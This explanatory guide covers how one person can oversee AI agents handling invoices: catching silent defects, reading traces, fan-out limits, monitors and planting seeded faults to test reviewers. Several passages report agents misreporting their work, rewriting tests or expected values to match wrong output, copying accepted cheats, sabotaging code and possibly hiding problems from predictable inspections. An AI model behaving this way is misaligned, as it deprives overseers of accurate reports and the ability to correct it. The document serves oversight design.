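After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where the silent defect remained. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Seeing their first-round results before the second round did not noticeably improve the match between confidence and success. An employer therefore learns very little from a manager's stated confidence in a batch.

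Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. So the manager might usefully ask herself whether she checked this batch less carefully than usual, but her employer should not use such ratings to compare her with another owner.

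Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent 62 per cent of their time on the successful tasks not typing, against 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable sign of whether someone was checking effectively.

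More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with success. This further supports choosing an owner who knows accounts over one who has used a lot of agents.

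A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It does fit their earlier interviews with regular AI users, one of whom said that finding an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". If the effect is real, the manager will check the next batch closely after an obvious error but relax as soon as one batch turns out well, so a written list of checks would protect her better than the alertness that follows an error.

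People improved during the session, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (about 92 and 91 per cent of cases), but they recognised the defect more often in the second. Their checks also seemed better aimed, though that difference could be due to chance. Seeing their earlier results and practising the tasks may both have helped.

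These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the defect. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore does not show what share of errors an owner would catch at work.

### Choosing a check that reveals the fault

One task was to calculate what each club member owed. Approved charges counted towards the total, refunds reduced it and cancelled charges had no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table shows three tests someone might try, with made-up amounts.

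| Test | Result from correct code | Result from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of £40 | £40 | £40 |
| An approved charge of £40 and a cancelled charge of £25 | £40 | £40 |
| An approved charge of £40 and a refund of £40 | £0 | £40 |

Only the third test gives a different result when the code is wrong, though all three are sensible and the second deals with a real complication in the task. Someone who ran just the first two could truthfully report having tested the code twice without knowing whether it handles refunds correctly.

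This suggests a method with three steps: name something that could be wrong, choose evidence that would look different if it were, and then read the result with that difference in mind. The second step has a simple basis in probability. For any particular fault,

odds of the fault after the check = odds before × P(result if the fault is there) ÷ P(result if it is not)

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the code ignores refunds. The test with the cancelled charge gives £40 whether or not the code has this fault, so the chance stays at one in ten however many times anyone runs it. The test with the refund gives £0 only if the code subtracts refunds, so a result of £0 reduces the chance to zero, though the code could still have other faults.

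The third step is harder than it sounds. In five cases, participants had revealing evidence in front of them and didn't recognise it. Writing down the expected answer before running the test would probably help, because someone who has written "should be zero" is less likely to overlook a result of £40. The owner then needs to repeat the same test after any repair, since four participants recognised the defect but still handed over faulty code.

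The other tasks show what kinds of cases tend to be revealing.

| The agent's task | Silent defect | A case that reveals it | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | It also merged classes that were back to back | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | It left people out of their second class | One person attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
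| Report each machine's latest status | It kept the first reading in the list | A machine has two readings, with the newer one listed second | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | It kept each person's first listed request instead of their earliest | A person has two requests, with the earlier one listed second | 5 of 11 |
| Combine duplicate labels | It separated labels that differed only in capital letters | The list contains both "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
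| Total each member's charges | It ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The cases that reveal mistakes involve exact boundaries, repeated entries, records in an unexpected order and amounts that cancel out. Among invoices, the manager could look for a payment of exactly £1,000, an order a supplier billed twice, a delivery that came in two parts, or a credit note the agent should have left alone.

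Suppose she worries that the agent has queued payments for goods that never arrived. She could pick 20 of the 300 invoices at random and compare each with its delivery record. If six of the 300 had this error, her sample would miss all six about 66 per cent of the time. So if she had thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such a problem, finding no errors in the sample should lower her estimate only to about 7 per cent.

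She would do better to search the payment queue for orders that the warehouse lists as undelivered. If the agent has done its job, none of them will be there. This takes less time than checking 20 invoices and would find all six errors, provided the warehouse's list is accurate. But if every order in the batch did arrive, the search will find nothing even if the agent never checks deliveries. In that case she needs to test the agent with an undelivered order from her set of difficult invoices.

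Random samples are still useful because they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. The manager could check a few random invoices after she has dealt with the faults she can name.

### Reading the trace

The most obvious evidence about a finished job is the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a February 2026 paper from a team at Microsoft Research, describes three studies of traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that works with websites.

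In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace, which lists every step alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a food order. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

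People found the traces long and repetitive, so the team tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the specification. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task on average, compared with about six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

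Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can choose sensible steps and carry one out badly. A flowchart of the invoice agent's work might show "find order", "compare delivery" and "queue payment", and it would look the same if the agent had compared the invoice with last month's delivery.

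For the final study, the team added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when a participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
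| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The slightly higher accuracy is even less encouraging because the new display didn't help participants catch more wrong answers. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 with each display, and the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers than with the ordinary trace. With so few participants, these differences are all imprecise, but the rise in misplaced confidence was the largest effect and would worry an owner most.

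How the team made the display may help explain this result. They marked the requirements by hand as met, unmet or unknown, following the agent's account. Agents sometimes misreport what they have done, and if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The display therefore let participants navigate the agent's account more quickly, but it added no independent evidence about whether the account was true.

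The list of assumptions seems more valuable than the ticks, and participants in the second study praised it. An entry such as "treated a signed delivery note as proof that the whole order arrived" would give the finance manager a specific assumption to test, which she could do by looking up an order that came in several parts.

### Shortcuts and what they miss

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025 and found that they had devised their own ways to cope with more work than they could read. The study, published in June 2026, identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing its finished work.

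Developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which they found hard partly because they had not written the code. Asking the agent for a correction could mean reviewing everything again, because the agent might also have changed something else. For an invoice batch, this risk is a reason to have software list every entry that changed in the corrected version.

To save time, some developers checked the agent's plan and, if it looked right, assumed the agent had followed it without examining the steps. But reading a plan can't show whether the agent departed from it. Others skimmed the output, which can reveal a missing file or an absurd total but is unlikely to reveal a refund that the code never subtracted.

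Many people treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. This can be a good shortcut if the tests are good, and one developer argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. But a passed test is evidence only about the faults that would have made it fail, and in *Looks Fine to Me* every silent defect had passed the compulsory checks.

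Developers also tended to trust the agent with unfamiliar work. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone can review, but this one makes people rely most on the agent when they are unlikely to notice its mistakes. If the invoice agent starts handling customs duties, which the manager knows nothing about, she should ask a colleague who understands them to check those invoices.

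### Asking the agent to check its own work

An agent can run far more tests than a person can, so it makes sense to let it test its own work. But it may misunderstand the job and then test its work against the same misunderstanding. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that software tests written by the process that wrote the code inherit that process's assumptions. If the invoice agent treats an order number as proof of delivery, it can check all 300 invoices for order numbers and report a perfect result.

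*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 cases in which agents submitted engineering code that failed independent tests. A panel of language models classified what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks, and one case could have several problems. In 73.1 per cent of cases, the checks left out relevant conditions, and in 70.3 per cent, the agent relied on general properties that incorrect code can also have. People showed much the same weaknesses in *Looks Fine to Me*.

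In 28.5 per cent of the cases where the work had failed, the agent's tests contained the same error or unproven assumption as its code. In 12 per cent, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. One agent had a correct expected value, saw that its code gave a different one, and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. These percentages cover only failed work, so they don't show how often self-checking fails overall.

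An agent's check of its own work is much better evidence when the agent has to consult something outside its own reasoning. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four models on designing simple mechanical parts by writing code. In a single attempt, the models declared the part finished 98 per cent of the time, and 14.1 per cent of attempts were silent failures, in which the part looked valid but was wrong. In another arrangement, software measured each part and gave the agent the measurements, but no verdict on whether they were right. The agent could not declare the part finished until it had seen measurements of the final version. Silent failures fell to 3.2 per cent, and the share of parts declared finished that were correct rose from 64 to 96 per cent.

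The measurements alone did not account for this. Rodrigues and colleagues also tested agents that received the same measurements but could declare a newly changed part finished before measuring it. These agents produced 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with 5 under the stricter rule. The study covered only 13 tasks, but an employer could easily copy the rule. For example, the invoice system could mark a batch as finished only after retrieving the delivery record for every payment in the final list. The system, not the agent, should attach those records.

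Human review of an agent's tests is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about a program's behaviour that a computer can test. The programmers were right about 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. A concrete case with a known answer, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, is probably easier to judge than a general rule.

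### Asking a second model

One of the interviewed developers gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when their answers were similar. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the agents made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to coincide, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

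Looking for contradictions does not fully solve this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined pairs of models that judged the same claims. Sometimes both accepted a false claim, but a contradiction revealed the error, for example because one of them had also accepted the opposite claim. In other cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent and a search for contradictions could not find the mistake.

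A second review can find errors that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by one AI model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so its advantage may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper reviewer from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

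Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. In both kinds of review, fewer than a third of the reported problems matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted. The manager should expect a second model to produce some useful leads and many false ones, and should not approve payment just because a review finds no problems.

Results are better when the second model has a separate job and an independent standard to test against. Hamdi and colleagues had one model write engineering code and another test it. The tester could run the code but not read it, and it worked out the expected results from the written specification. Only the tester could approve the code for submission. The better of two pairings had an estimated 88.8 per cent chance of getting three correct results in three attempts, compared with 68.8 and 79.4 per cent for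 the same two models each writing code alone in a single pass. The comparison somewhat favours the pair, which could also run and revise the code. Across both pairings, 16 of the 170 programs the testers approved were wrong.

"Does this batch look right?" is therefore a poor question for the finance manager to ask either model, particularly if the second is given the first one's explanation. She could instead give the second model access to the warehouse records and ask it to list every queued payment whose order has not fully arrived, with the record number for each. She can then check any payments it lists by opening their records. If it lists none, she still has to find out whether it would detect one, for example by including a payment for an order she knows has not arrived. The company may not need a second model for a question this exact, since an ordinary database search can compare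 the queued payments with the warehouse records.

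## How many agents one person can oversee, and for how long

The finance manager might need ten minutes to check one finished batch carefully, which is manageable while she owns one agent. If the agent does well, her employer will probably give her others, such as one that approves expense claims and one that chases late-paying customers. Her employer could easily list her as the owner of twenty agents, so somebody has to work out how many she can oversee.

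### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a simple way to estimate the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working properly again. While one robot runs alone, she can attend to others, so

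fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra one is the robot that is running alone in the meantime.

Suppose an agent can run for 30 minutes between reviews. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a silent defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. The fan-out would be 6.2 agents if each review took 5.8 minutes and 3.8 if each took 10.8 minutes. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) count only interactions that fit completely into the neglect time, so in practice one person could oversee six agents with the shorter reviews and three with the longer ones.

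An owner who works at the pace of the people who missed defects can therefore run twice as many agents, and she will look twice as productive to an employer that counts only agents. These numbers are only illustrative, because the times cover whole programming tasks, including prompts and repairs, and the link between time and success is only a correlation. A manager who spends 10.8 minutes on a batch of invoices may still miss the fault.

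Six and three are also upper limits. The formula applies to identical robots that don't affect one another, but an error by an expenses agent could force the manager to recheck invoices in the same ledger. The formula also leaves no time for other work, since with six agents she would spend 34.8 of every 35.8 minutes reviewing.

Neglect time is harder to establish for an agent than for a robot. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a simple robot drives until it meets a tree or a rock and then stops, so anyone can see that it needs help. An invoice agent that misreads delivery records keeps queuing payments at full speed, so the manager has to set its neglect time herself, based on how much unchecked work the company could correct. A review at four may be early enough if she can cancel payments until five, but if an agent emails customers, it may be too late to correct even the first message.

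The owner may also misjudge how long an agent can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run alone from how long a person thinks it can. In the study, both of the usual fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. The further a person's estimate is from the robot's actual ability, the further the number of robots they manage falls below the number they could manage. An owner wastes time on unnecessary reviews if she distrusts a good agent, and she may return too late to a poor agent that she trusts.

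### When several agents need attention at once

Agents don't space out their problems evenly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the resulting delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The average wait was 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. In the busier sessions, accounting for these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped.

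Even the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, had a 36 per cent reduction. Operators struggled with another version, in which the software recommended ways to avoid busy periods. They fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But if unnoticed problems cause most of the delay, a clear signal that an agent needs attention may help its owner more than faster reviews would.

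Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier research in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The table applies both corrections to the example of an agent that can run for 30 minutes.

| | Reviews of 5.8 minutes | Reviews of 10.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 6.2 agents | 3.8 agents |
| Each review starts five minutes late | 3.8 agents | 2.9 agents |
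| No delays, but the owner is busy at most 70 per cent of the time | 4.3 agents | 2.6 agents |

Switching between agents also takes time, because the owner has to remember what the next agent was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time but couldn't measure it separately, since cursor movements didn't show when an operator had understood the new situation. Olsen and Goodrich expected interactions to take more effort as the number of robots grew, because the person has more to remember. Adding a fourth agent could therefore lengthen the owner's reviews of the other three.

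Shared deadlines make the waiting worse. If six invoice agents finish at four o'clock and each review takes 10.8 minutes, the manager will finish the last review at about 5:05, after the bank run, so she has to hold the last batch or hurry. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a person reviewing AI drafts, suggests that as the queue makes her time scarcer, she will let more medium-risk drafts through unchecked. In one calculation, the minimum risk at which she reviews a draft rises from about 0.11 to 0.33 when high-risk drafts become more common, which is when closer checking would be most useful. This is a model's prediction, not a measurement of real reviewers.

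An owner can have plenty of free time and still leave an agent waiting too long. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can run alone for long enough while the person deals with the others. Suppose the invoice agent can run alone for 30 minutes and needs a 10-minute review, the expenses agent can run for four hours and needs 20 minutes, and an agent that emails customers can run for 15 minutes and needs five. Together they would take up only about 58 per cent of the manager's time. But whenever she spends 20 minutes reviewing expenses, the email agent will exceed its 15-minute limit. She could have it save drafts instead, which can wait until she is free.

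Evidence suggests that people currently run only a few AI agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents, most commonly three. The developers often missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found that an agent had been stuck waiting for an answer. One returned to a window and couldn't remember what they had asked the agent to do.

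Long and colleagues then tested a planning tool and dashboard with 16 developers. With the new tools, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number participants expected to supervise comfortably rose from 2.56 to 4.00. Participants said it was much easier to notice when an agent had finished or needed them, but they did not rate their control over the agents or their success in redirecting them significantly higher. They didn't have to review the code either, so four is the average number of agents they felt able to keep working. They probably could not have checked the work of that many.

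### A budget for review time

The fan-out formula assumes that supervision is a person's whole job, but the finance manager has other work, so her calendar is likely to limit her first. Suppose she has two protected hours a week and each agent needs three reviews of 10.8 minutes, or 32.4 minutes in total. She can own three agents and have about 23 minutes left for phone calls and surprises. A fourth would exceed her two hours even in a week when nothing went wrong.

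Her employer needs a rule for when the work exceeds the budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. Above that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a rule, the manager will probably shorten each review, and the register will still show every agent as overseen.

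Sending an owner more cases for approval can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. Referring five hundred can lead to a worse outcome, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. The analysis relies on modelling, but the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

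### Losing the skill to take over

Even a sensible budget may stop working after a few years if the manager's skills decline. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when the system fails. The finance manager learned to recognise a doubtful invoice by processing thousands of ordinary ones. If the agent processes all the ordinary invoices, she loses that practice but still has to handle the ones it can't.

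Mitchell and colleagues apply this irony to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop, which is plausible but has not been measured. A tired overseer tends to approve anything that reads well. If the vendor treats those approvals as evidence of good work when training the agent, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and overseers may then check even less.

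Their argument also applies to people who learn a job with AI and never develop the underlying skill. The company might not notice for years, while the experienced manager is still there. When she retires, her most likely successors could be clerks who have never matched an invoice to a delivery by hand.

People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user must authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. This is a good reason to think overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that the overseer's skills decline.

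The most direct evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The doctors may have become used to the help, but differences between the patients or the seasons could also explain the change. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians after they had used AI.

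A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss afterwards. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, also describes that study's results as reassuring.

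A modest loss is still possible. In Norway, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95 per cent interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The studies measured different things, but a 15 or 20 per cent fall in the odds is within both intervals.

Doctors who use this kind of AI still move the instrument and search the screen themselves, so they keep practising. A manager whose agent processes every invoice gets much less practice, so she has more reason to worry if lack of practice causes skill loss. There is little direct evidence about people in her position, though one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

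### Rotation, practice and sampling

Mitchell and colleagues propose protecting overseers with measures including enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Rotation should help most with tiredness. It also gives the manager's deputy experience with the agent before an emergency. But each new reviewer has to learn what has already happened, so a handover halfway through a difficult batch could introduce errors. The company could change reviewers between batches and keep the same named owner, so everyone still knows who is responsible for the agent.

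Nobody has established how long a person can safely review an agent's work without a break. An employer could start with 45-minute sessions and check whether reviewers catch fewer errors towards the end.

Practice without the agent does more to protect the manager's knowledge of invoices. Every Friday, she and her clerks could process ten randomly chosen invoices by hand before seeing the agent's results. This would train possible successors, provide an independent comparison with the agent's work, and keep the manual procedure usable if the agent had to stop. At six minutes each, the ten invoices would take an hour of staff time. That is half of the manager's protected time, so the clerks should do most of them.

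Sampling saves time, but a small sample can easily miss a rare fault, as with the 20 invoices from the backlog of 300. For a 95 per cent chance that a random sample contains at least one faulty payment, she needs roughly

sample size = 3 ÷ share of payments that are faulty

To have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one faulty payment, the owner needs to examine a random sample of 60 payments if 5 per cent are faulty, or 300 if 1 per cent are. If she recognises only four in ten of the faulty payments she examines, she needs about 150 or 750. Sampling therefore suits routine payments, but not the first payments to changed bank accounts, which she already approves individually.

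She should draw the sample after the agent has finished. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems from her. For example, if she always checked only the ten largest payments, she would never see a problem in the smaller ones.

### Can automated monitors widen one person's reach?

An employer could reasonably object that software should do most of the monitoring, because Claude Code's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. A reliable monitor could also lengthen the neglect time. If each agent could run for two hours instead of 30 minutes, an owner whose reviews took 10.8 minutes could oversee twelve agents instead of three, before allowing for delays or other work.

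She would then depend on the monitor as much as on her own reviews. She should be able to answer these questions about it:

- Which faults does it look for, and which can't it detect?
- Does it read the company's records or only the agent's account of its work?
- How many faults and false alarms did it produce when someone tested it on cases with known answers?
- Does it use the same model as the agent, and who tells her when either one changes?
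- Does it hold doubtful work or only send a warning?
- How would she know if it had stopped running?

Holding doubtful work until the owner approves it is much safer than relying on warnings. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. The finance manager's monitor should therefore keep a suspicious payment out of the payment run until she releases it.

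A broken monitor can be hard to notice because it produces no alerts, just like a working monitor on a quiet day. The manager could send a dummy invoice with a known fault through a test queue each week. If no alert arrived, she would pause the agents that depend on the monitor or review more of their work herself.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that monitoring should direct people's scarce attention to the cases that need judgement, while a named person keeps the final decision. This division of work is sensible, but it worsens Bainbridge's irony. The monitor clears the easy invoices and leaves the manager with the difficult ones, which take longer, and she now gets less everyday practice for handling them. Her review budget has to reflect those cases. If each one takes 25 minutes, she can finish only four in her two protected hours, however many agents the fan-out formula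 allows.

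## Measuring whether an owner's oversight works

Two protected hours a week give the finance manager time to review her agents' work, but they don't show that she would catch a forged invoice. Her employer could test this by planting one. Such an invoice is a seeded fault, meaning an error or forbidden request planted to see whether the overseer notices it. Most organisations rely on evidence that is easier to collect, such as training certificates, approval logs and the owner's opinion of her own work.

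### Why certificates, logs and confidence are weak evidence

A certificate shows that the owner finished a course. US airport screeners must complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job, and pass certification tests, before they screen anyone. Yet the Transportation Security Administration still sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items to see whether certified screeners find them, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

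The totals in an approval log don't show whether the owner's decisions were correct. Two managers could each refuse 10 of 500 payments and have the same totals, even if one stopped ten forgeries while the other held up payments to ten honest suppliers and paid the forgers.

Confidence is no better a measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers were usually confident about code that still contained a silent defect, and people can fail to notice that a whole system is breaking down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 recordings of heart sounds with help from an AI. The AI was right about 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60 per cent, 50 per cent and finally none. The participants' accuracy fell from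 81 to 58 per cent. Afterwards, only six of them mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout, but the participants became less sure of them, and some switched to the AI's wrong answer. If the finance manager reports that the agent "has been fine lately", her employer learns little about the agent.

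### What to plant

The company's internal auditor could write twenty faulty requests and twenty sound ones. Every faulty request needs a sound one that looks equally odd. Otherwise, a manager who refused anything unusual would get a perfect score.

| Seeded fault | What gives it away | Sound request that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to a forged bank account | The log shows no phone call to the supplier | A changed account that a clerk confirmed by phone |
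| £12,420 for chairs ordered at £12,240 | The order form | A higher price that the purchasing team agreed in writing |
| Payment in full when one pallet of three has arrived | The delivery record | An order that arrived complete, but in three parts |
| A second invoice for an order the company has already paid | The ledger | Two genuine orders for the same amount in one week |
| A request to edit a supplier's bank details | The signed table of permissions | A request to email the supplier about its details |
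| A proposal to hold a valid payment to a sole trader | The order and delivery record agree | A proposal to hold a payment with no delivery record |

The table ends with a mistaken hold because people may correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 or, in other versions, 2. When the existing mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the fair mark if the existing one was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When it was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. The finance manager might similarly defer to the agent when it treats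 suppliers too strictly, and a test made up only of overpayments could miss this.

Each fault in the test must be one that a person could find by looking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that successful monitoring depends on both the quality of the available cues and the overseer's ability to interpret them. If the manager's screen leaves out the phone log and she misses a forgery, that is evidence of a problem with the screen. Two people who understand accounting should therefore judge every item beforehand, using only what she will see, and drop any they can't agree on.

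The heart-sound experiment suggests adding a slow decline in the agent's accuracy. On a test copy of the system, the agent could misread one delivery record in the first batch, three in the second and six in the third. The auditor would record when the manager paused the agent.

### How often to plant faults, and how to keep them harmless

The airport software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images also tests screeners continuously, using 1 to 4 per cent of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). If the finance manager answers 50 requests a week and 3 per cent are seeded faults, she will see one or two a week, and the company will need about three months to collect twenty results.

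A single session of forty requests, half of them faulty, would be quicker, but it would probably show the best she can do, because people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. The company could hold one before she takes over the agent and then plant faults at a low rate in her normal work. Planted targets can make people better at finding real ones, so her score describes her oversight only while the planting continues.

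Authorities differ on whether to plant faults in a live system. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which the vendor supplies and the employer uses before release and in training. In its example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. Airports test screeners on real passengers' bags, but the fake weapon is only an image, and the screener checks the bag again without the image.

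A payment can do more damage than an image, so if the company plants faults in the live queue, a separate rule in the payment system should block them even when the manager approves them. The auditor should confirm that the rule works before relying on it. The phone number on a planted request should reach a colleague who plays the supplier. Other agents should not be able to read the planted records, since the agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that appeared to have been accepted. A company that can't arrange all this should use a test copy with a dummy bank account.

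### Whether to warn the owner

Buser and colleagues analysed the results of screeners who knew that the software was testing them. Telling the manager that tests happen, but not when, seems the best compromise. If she discovered a secret test, she might stop trusting her employer, and if she knew the date, the test would measure her when she was being most careful.

Even a general warning may raise her score. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that seeded tests plausibly overstate how much people detect in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Unrealistic faults make this worse. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. If every seeded invoice came from an unfamiliar supplier, the manager would learn to recognise tests instead of forgeries.

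Someone outside the owner's team should run the test. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration decided that results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests, according to GAO.

### What 18 out of 20 means

If the manager catches 18 of 20 seeded faults, her score is 90 per cent, but another set of twenty might have given her 80 or 95. A 95 per cent interval is the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with her result. The Wilson interval suits small tests:

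[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

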